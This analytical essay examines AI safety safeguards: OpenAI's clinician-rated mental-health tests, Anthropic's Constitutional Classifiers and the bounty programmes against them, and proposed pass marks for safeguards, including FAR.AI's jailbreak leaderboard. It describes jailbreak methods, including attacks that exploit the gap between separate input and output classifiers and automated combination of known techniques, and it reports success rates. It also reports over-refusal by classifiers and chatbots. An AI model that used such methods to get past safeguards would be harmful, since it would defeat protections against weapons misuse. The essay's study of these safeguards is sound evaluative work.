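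That selection also makes the new model's improvement look larger. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly and almost any different model would have looked better. The clinicians' comparison shows a smaller improvement, even though its baseline was an older model, GPT-4o.

In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version. It did not give the starting rates, so a 65% fall could mean going from 20 bad replies in 100 to seven, or from two in 1,000 to fewer than one. With more than a million people a week in the group at risk, a court would want to know those rates.

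OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In its later system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its hardest tests are typically very long conversations that include bad replies from earlier models, so the new model has to recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to test the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August.

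### When clinicians disagree

The clinicians often disagreed about the same reply. When they judged whether a reply was desirable or undesirable, they reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so statisticians often correct for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

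A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the clinicians approved about half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would lie between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would lie between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI gave only the raw percentages, so either could be true.

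The disagreement may be ordinary error. If every reply had a right verdict and the clinicians made their mistakes independently, 74% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right about 94% of the time, and the remedy would be more raters. But clinicians may also differ for good professional reasons, for instance over how soon to mention a hotline to someone who is only beginning to talk. In that case, more raters would show which opinion is more popular, but not whether it is correct.

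A regulator that required "the correct response" to a user in distress would therefore be requiring something clinicians can't consistently identify. The English *Bolam* rule, a test based on responsible professional opinion, suggests a more workable standard. Under it, a developer would be responsible for replies that almost every clinician rejects, such as instructions for self-harm, and would have some discretion over other replies. For the same reason, a score of 92% means only that the model followed OpenAI's guide in 92% of the test cases, and the share of clinicians who would have approved may be different.

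Researchers outside the company have run into the same difficulty. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The models scored lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). To find out why, the researchers asked clinicians to label individual turns, but the labels were too inconsistent to use, and the researchers declined to offer an explanation.

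### What clinicians notice that red-teamers miss

Red-teamers mostly look for forbidden output, while clinicians also notice what a reply leaves out. In *DistressBench*, models often recognised a crisis by every criterion the clinicians had set, but in 35.3% of those conversations they missed at least one necessary action, such as naming the right crisis service. Harmful output was not the main failure, and a red-teamer looking for dangerous content would have passed many of those replies.

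Clinicians can also recognise when a chatbot overreacts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and ratings from 50 clinicians. The chatbots recognised most emergencies but missed some, and they often treated milder cases as more urgent than they were. Such overreaction is close to over-refusal, since a person who mentions a bad week and gets a list of emergency numbers may not mention it again. A developer that counted only missed emergencies would have no reason to correct the overreaction.

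Some warning signs of suicide risk are indirect or depend on the user's culture. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which Wei and colleagues simulated 15-turn conversations containing such signs. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%. In another study the paper reviews, models became more likely to acknowledge the risk after several disclosures, but 14% of replies still encouraged the user to keep chatting.

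People in distress also often turn down help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) audited 17 chatbots from eight companies, using scripted conversations that continued after the user declined help. Tests that end when the model suggests a hotline miss this stage. The researchers connected to the models directly, without the hidden instructions that companies usually add, so the audit tested the models more than the finished apps.

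### What a company's own panel cannot show

OpenAI chose the clinicians, set their questions and decided which results to publish. It didn't report whether the raters knew which model had written a reply, which matters because they were judging whether their client's models had improved. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading. They worked for Spring Health, a mental-health company, so they were independent of the chatbots' makers but not of the industry.

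OpenAI listed psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on the panel, but no crisis-line workers and nobody who had been through such a crisis as a patient. The clinicians rated written replies, and a good rating doesn't prove that a reply made the person who received it any safer.

Outsiders, by contrast, can seldom see real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that most safety tests in this field are small and simulated, and that nobody knows how closely they resemble the way people really write. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot. For now, the companies with the best data also have the most to lose if that data reflects badly on their products.

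The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an independent warning about ChatGPT in *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and gave ChatGPT 20 prompts in each role. According to Altiorem's summary of the report, *Fake friend*, 66% of the replies to prompts about eating disorders were harmful, and nearly half of the harmful replies on all topics offered personalised follow-up suggestions. The group has a cause to promote, and it tested ChatGPT before the October update. But it asked about eating disorders, which OpenAI's three categories didn't directly cover, and OpenAI later added them to its alerts for parents.

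OpenAI consulted differently on its principles for users under 18, getting feedback from the American Psychological Association. The principles commit OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships. A professional association has a public reputation and its own members to answer to, so it is probably freer to object than a clinician on a company's panel. But comments on a draft don't measure how often a model follows the principles, so a developer still needs someone to grade the model's replies.

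### New safeguards and uneven results in 2026

The clinicians' work continued into 2026. That May, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short notes that record signs of serious danger for use in later conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note, how much earlier conversation was relevant and how long the model should take it into account. The company reported that safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations, but again gave no starting rates. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes about vulnerable people.

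*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published the same month, describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. This goes further than providing a hotline number, because someone who knows the user can act even if the user doesn't.

Progress on one model did not always carry over to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports tests in which a simulated user keeps up a long and deliberately difficult conversation. On self-harm, 97.7% of GPT-5.4's messages stayed within policy, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship. On other mental-health conversations, Sol did better than both earlier models, at 99.1%. These are extreme cases, and OpenAI forecast from real conversations that disallowed mental-health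 replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even so, a developer that relied on last year's consultation without retesting each release would have missed the decline on self-harm.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than Sol in conversations where a risk of self-harm or violence emerges only gradually, and in all six categories of new tests for users under 18. Sol had done worse than GPT-5.4 on self-harm, so Astra's improvement over Sol doesn't show that it matched GPT-5.4 in that area.

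### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

The under-18 tests were part of a larger effort. In August 2026, OpenAI launched default protections for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The protections include break reminders, limits on sensitive content, and alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's.

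The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer and ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. The institute takes money from the technology industry, including some of the companies it evaluates, but says it controls its own findings.

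Its results were mixed. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports for the institute that ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinical reviewers had decided that a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The comparison shows that the new protections didn't prevent these declines, but it can't prove that teen mode caused them, because OpenAI may have changed other things in those weeks.

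Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in conversations lasting up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts. OpenAI replied that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work, because linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. If OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who sets up the controls during a crisis, when many would first think to do so, may get no alerts for the first few hours.

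On the same day, OpenAI published its own figures on teenage use. Geo News reports that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many of those chats would have ended anyway.

These protections don't help a teenager whom ChatGPT classifies as an adult. Fowler reports that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to teen mode. Developers can easily foresee that children will bypass this safeguard by entering a false birth date to get the adult version.

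## Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse

Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons have to hold against people who will spend weeks trying to bypass them, and a failure could kill a great many people. Anthropic's main safeguard in this field is a set of classifiers called Constitutional Classifiers. The company has published their design, several rounds of tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

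### Rules, examples and screening

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and forbidden kinds. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Anthropic's blog post about the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The permitted list is meant to limit over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on forbidden material could easily learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

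The researchers then generated training examples using a version of Claude that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote questions for every category in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks, and added harmless questions from contractors. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and quickly generate new examples without collecting thousands of real conversations about weapons.

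The finished system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also cuts off more harmless answers, such as those to chemistry students.

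### The tests of early 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. After two months and an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although nine of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to more than six questions.

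The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

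The 0.38% applies only to rules about chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same improved method with the broader rules from the bounty programme, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 4.4% is the success rate for a collection of attacks that the researchers assembled, and real attackers may choose better or worse ones.

The researchers also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of questions from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Both rates are low, probably because many participants had altered the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training alone did very little against determined people, which supports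 NIST's description of such safeguards as brittle.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It later estimated that each of them had needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

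The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working against the same defenses. But the prizes were modest, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people with a stronger incentive might find stronger attacks.

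The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty programme asked only for universal jailbreaks, because a partial one that answered some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. The researchers made this choice because they think a non-expert needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step of a long process and can't tell when one is wrong. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a person with some training may need help with only two steps, which raises the chance to 36%. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already know most of what they need.

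### The 2026 version

By January 2026 Anthropic had replaced this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing found attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. An answer can look harmless on its own but be plainly harmful when read with the question that prompted it. The new "exchange classifier" therefore scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

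This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers split the job into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more compute. The first stage can raise more false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

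| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, they found one serious flaw, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in reasonable detail. They found no universal jailbreak.

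The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the improvements in refusal rate and robustness are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 3.7 expected at the older design's rate. If the new system were no better, and flaws turned up at random, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for greater robustness is therefore suggestive but limited.

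Outside experts who were not in the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme therefore shows only what its participants can do in the time they choose to give it, and a better-equipped attacker may find a universal jailbreak even if no participant did.

### What the ASL-3 standard covers

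Anthropic began relying on the classifiers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the model as the company's first released under the ASL-3 standard. The standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that requires stronger protection as models become more capable. Earlier models had only the ASL-2 protections, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 applies when a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when Anthropic can't rule that out. It also requires security measures meant to prevent theft of the model's weights.

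The policy requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely routes to such weapons and put significant obstacles in the way. The report admits that stricter readings are possible, including one that would require safeguards that always work.

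That interpretation leaves out fraud, hacking and self-harm, which the ASL-3 safeguards do not target. Even within its field, Anthropic concentrates on a person who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it claims less protection where a little help would be enough or where the attacker takes a different technical route. It consulted outside specialists, including Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, about which threats to prioritize. This is the same exercise as NIST's threat profiles and has the same weakness, since the safeguard can be no better than the list of threats it is based on.

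The classifiers are one of several layers of defence. Heavier classifiers review conversations afterwards, when speed no longer matters, to find jailbreaks that got past the first check. A permanent bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. For a skilled person who needs 50 hours, the top payment equals $520 an hour, which Anthropic hopes will compete with the black market. Contractors watch forums and illicit markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

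When Anthropic learns of a weakness through one of these channels, it can often adjust the classifiers in one to ten days, though a deeper flaw may take weeks or months to fix. In a trial of the quick method, staff split about 16,000 old red-team prompts by date, had a model write variations on the earlier half, and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took under an hour and evaluation one or two more, though releasing the new classifier could take days. However, false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If every patch has a similar effect, a developer that keeps fixing jailbreaks will block more and more legitimate biology unless it also trains on new harmless examples, as Anthropic proposes.

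### Why Anthropic accepts the remaining risk

Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on one day in every five to ten, or less often, which is at most 73 days a year. In a lawsuit, this estimate would establish that the company foresaw that people would get past its classifiers.

Anthropic still considers the risk acceptable, for several reasons. A would-be attacker needs help for much longer than a jailbreak is likely to last. Most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. A private jailbreak would have to escape the notice of bounty hunters and everyone else looking for one. Before the classifiers, anybody could find a working universal jailbreak for most models with an internet search, so the safeguards remove the easiest route even if harder ones remain.

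The first reason is the weakest, as Anthropic acknowledges. It is unsure whether someone could get a usable plan in a short session and then carry it out without the model. If that is possible, one day in ten would be enough.

Anthropic's baseline is more demanding than NIST's, which includes existing AI models. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, so the comparison doesn't get easier as the industry's models improve. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, decided it had been met, and can revise it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the policy.

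### A worked example

Suppose people make ten attempts a day to get forbidden help, or 1,000 over 100 days. If the attempts are independent, the 2025 success rates give 860 successes without the classifiers and 44 with them.

Now suppose that on the first day someone publishes a universal jailbreak, that everyone uses it, and that it works every time until Anthropic fixes it. If N is the number of attempts, f the share of the period in which the jailbreak works, and p the success rate the rest of the time, then

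successes = N × [f + (1 − f) × p]

| Situation | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| No classifiers, independent attempts | 860 |
| Classifiers, independent attempts | 44 |
| Shared jailbreak, fixed after 1 day | 54 |
| Shared jailbreak, fixed after 10 days | 140 |
| Shared jailbreak, fixed after 50 days | 522 |
| Shared jailbreak, never fixed | 1,000 |

In the ten-day case, if engineers halve the ordinary success rate from 4.4% to 2.2%, successes fall from 140 to about 120. If they instead fix the jailbreak in five days, successes fall to about 92. Once a jailbreak circulates, most successes come from the days when it works, so a developer prevents more of them by fixing the jailbreak sooner than by improving the classifier's average performance.

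Those days include the time before anyone at the company notices. Anthropic's range of one to ten days covers only the repair, so a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for a month and takes two days to fix has worked for 32 days. Monitoring and bounties therefore matter as much as the classifier. Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten corresponds to 140 to 235 successes, which is three to five times the number implied by the 4.4% figure but still far below 860. The example overstates the danger in one respect, because real jailbreaks spread unevenly and often degrade the answers.

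A success isn't yet a harm. To compare the safeguard with its costs, as Judge Hand's formula requires, the calculation needs two more terms:

expected harm = successes × chance that a success leads to an attack × loss from the attack

If one success in 100,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and that attack costs $10 billion, each success adds $100,000 of expected harm. Over the 100 days, the total expected harm would be $86 million without classifiers and $14 million with classifiers and a ten-day leak, so the classifiers would prevent $72 million of it.

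Over-refusal also has a cost. If the service handles ten million requests a day and each wrongful refusal costs the user a dollar's worth of time, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% costs $3.8 million over the same period, and a rate of 0.05% costs $500,000. Both costs are well worth paying. The prototype's 44% rate would have cost $440 million, far more than it could save.

These results depend on invented numbers, especially the chance that a success leads to an attack. If that chance is 100 times smaller, the classifiers save only $720,000, which would justify a refusal rate of 0.05%, before the cost of computing, but not 0.38%. Anthropic says that nobody can currently estimate this risk with confidence, which is why it uses a qualitative standard. A court applying Hand's formula would also lack this estimate, but it could still ask whether the developer had reduced the problems that can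 be measured, such as false alarms and delays in patching.

### False alarms on Claude Fable 5

A refusal rate averaged over all users does not show which users are wrongly refused. If biologists and chemists sent 1% of all requests and received every wrongful refusal, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean that 38% of their requests were wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false alarms was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

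Anthropic's best-known trouble of this kind came with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request, the system passes it to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously and that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% in the January paper, because a session may contain many requests and Fable's safeguards also cover hacking.

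*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch the system diverted almost every question about biology. Users complained that harmless requests set it off and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic defended the system by saying that Fable 5 could outdo experts at some biological tasks and that, in its own tests, the model could give a would-be weapon maker abilities "they could not find anywhere else". Good and bad uses of biology are also hard to separate. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

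In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones more precisely. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut diversions of biology requests by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions such as how to interpret a lab result. Diverted requests now went to Opus 5, a stronger model than the previous substitute. The system still restricted sensitive work in virology and toxicology. The 85% figure measures only convenience, and anyone judging the new rules would also want to know how many additional dangerous requests they let through.

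Anthropic has also offered exemptions to vetted professional users since 2025. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without some of its safeguards. Vetting helps a university laboratory more than a student working alone. It also gives attackers a reason to steal approved customers' logins, and Anthropic lists such theft among the threats it has to watch.

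### Innocent-looking requests and open models

An attacker might avoid the forbidden questions and ask about harmless-looking topics that are useful only in combination. Anthropic considers this unlikely to provide much help, because it designed the classifiers to catch such attempts. The red-team exercises don't really test whether the classifiers do so, since they asked people to get answers to a fixed list of plainly forbidden questions. A classifier that scores each conversation separately also can't take into account what the same person asked from other accounts or asked another company's model. Reviewing conversations afterwards may help with the other accounts, but not with the other company's model.

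The surest defence against misuse split into small requests would be to block far more of biology, roughly as Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic abandoned that approach after two months because of its effect on legitimate users. The more a developer guards against this kind of misuse, the more it harms people who ask the same questions for good reasons, and no threshold removes that conflict.

Others object that a person whom Claude turns away can download an open-weight model and switch off any classifier it has. If that model is just as good at the task, Anthropic's safeguard prevents very little, and researchers still face false alarms. But if Fable 5 can give help that is unavailable elsewhere, the classifiers keep something useful from attackers. That benefit shrinks as open models catch up, so a developer that takes marginal risk seriously should revisit the trade-off each time the gap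 narrows. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline, though otherwise a strength, does not prompt it to do so.

### The pause of November 2026

Within weeks of Fable 5's launch, a jailbreak technique, apparently for getting help with hacking, prompted US export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. However, a known attack is easier to block than a new one, so this result gives little indication of how well the safeguards would handle the next attack.

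On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to keep safety and security measures in step with development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports a separate delay to training the next model.

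In the essay that carried the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it. The pause is at least a costly way of acting on that optimism. NIST's guidelines recommend delaying a release when the remaining risk is too high, and a company that gives up revenue by delaying has better evidence of care than one that only promises to delay.

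The pause applies to new models, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. Someone harmed through a jailbreak of Fable 5.2 could ask why filters that were too weak for the next model were good enough for this one. Anthropic could answer that each successful jailbreak does more damage on a more capable model, so a filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for its successor. This answer is sound in principle, but to rely on it Anthropic would need to show how it measured the difference in damage before it released Fable 5.2.

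## Pass marks for safeguards that can be beaten

Anthropic decided for itself that its classifiers were good enough. An outside body could make that decision instead by setting a number that a safeguard must reach. Three bodies have set or proposed such a minimum, and none of them requires a safeguard that nobody can beat. US regulators set one for medicine bottles in the 1970s, and a Chinese standards committee has set one for chatbots. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, proposed one for models that could help people build weapons or break into computers.

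### Packages that some children can open

In the United States, aspirin, turpentine, some furniture polishes and many other household products must come in child-resistant packaging. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* defines this as packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time but not difficult for normal adults to use. The definition does not require "packaging which all such children cannot open".

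Testers hand the package to children aged 42 to 51 months, two at a time, and ask them to open it. After five minutes, the testers show them how it opens and give them five more minutes. For the package to pass, at least 85% of the children must fail to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end.

The test begins with 50 children. The package passes at once if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. If the result is unclear, testers add more groups of 50, up to 200 children. With 200, the package passes if no more than 30 open it in the first five minutes and no more than 40 in the full ten. The limits for the first 50 children are proportionally stricter because a package is more likely to pass a small test by luck. If 20% of all children could open a package, the chance that five or fewer of the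 first 50 would do so is only about 5%.

At least 90% of a panel of older adults must also be able to use the package. In 1995 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) replaced younger adults with senior adults on most of these panels. A grandparent who can't manage a cap may leave it off, so it no longer protects children. Manufacturers may also sell one size in ordinary packaging if it is labelled for households without young children. Anthropic similarly exempts vetted laboratories from some of its classifiers.

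AI regulators could borrow much from these rules. The Commission may not prescribe a particular design, so manufacturers can look for cheaper ones. A package must also keep working for as many times as customers normally open it. A similar requirement for chatbots might have exposed the weakness of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations before OpenAI admitted it.

The percentages are harder to apply to AI safeguards. Testers may not offer the children a reward or tell them that the test is a game, and no child may try more than two packages, so the panel consists of beginners with little motivation, whereas NIST wants red-teamers to be experts with a reason to try hard. Attackers can also publish their methods, which small children don't do. If 40 of 200 children can open a package, it still protects the other 160, but if one of 200 attackers shares a universal jailbreak, the other 199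 can use it.

### China's refusal quotas

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published safety requirements for generative AI services in 2024. The requirements, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, cover training data, the model and the measures around it, and providers use them to assess their own services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but regulators refer to the committee's specifications when they enforce AI rules, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarises the requirements.

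Under the national standard, as Tech Jack Solutions describes it, a provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its service should refuse. When testers sample 300 of them, the service must refuse at least 95%, so it may answer no more than 15. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 legitimate questions. The service may refuse no more than 5% of 300 sampled from that bank, so a service that refuses everything would fail.

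A separate bank of test questions has to cover 31 categories of risk. These include political content that the Chinese government restricts, so a high refusal rate partly measures censorship. Setting two limits would work just as well with a different list of risks.

With a sample of 300, a service that exceeds the limit can still pass by luck. If the limit is 5%, a service that would answer 7% of the forbidden questions has about a one in ten chance of passing. If the provider could draw ten samples and report only the best, that chance would rise to about 65%. American packaging rules reduce this problem by fixing in advance when testers must stop and when they must test more children.

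Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard. Its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, questions in the introduction whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

A Western index also counts over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out matters of judgement such as bias.

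A combined score helps customers choose between products, but it makes a poor pass mark because strength on one measure can hide weakness on the other. Suppose refusals of harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score and answers to harmless ones counted for the rest. One model refuses every harmful request but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one. Both models would score 90, but both would fail the Chinese limits.

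### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tested ways around models' refusals using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it gets a model to help with more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Anthropic's first bounty programme required answers to all ten of its questions, so some jailbreaks that FAR.AI counts as universal would not have met Anthropic's standard.

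The researchers built software that combines known jailbreaking methods, most of them adapted from public sources, into more than 100 million possible variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team first tried all 1,500 on eight requests per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of those advanced to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round advanced to all 72.

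| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

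Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random variants were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model.

Without a jailbreak, all the models refused almost every request about chemicals and explosives. A test of only direct questions on those subjects would have shown hardly any difference between the models.

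Newer models weren't always safer. Expert-guided variants produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Neither the newer Claude and GPT models nor the previous ones had universal jailbreaks in these tests.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 is an average, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing the roughly $3,700 it had spent on the random search against Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. The search against Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5,000 and found 18.

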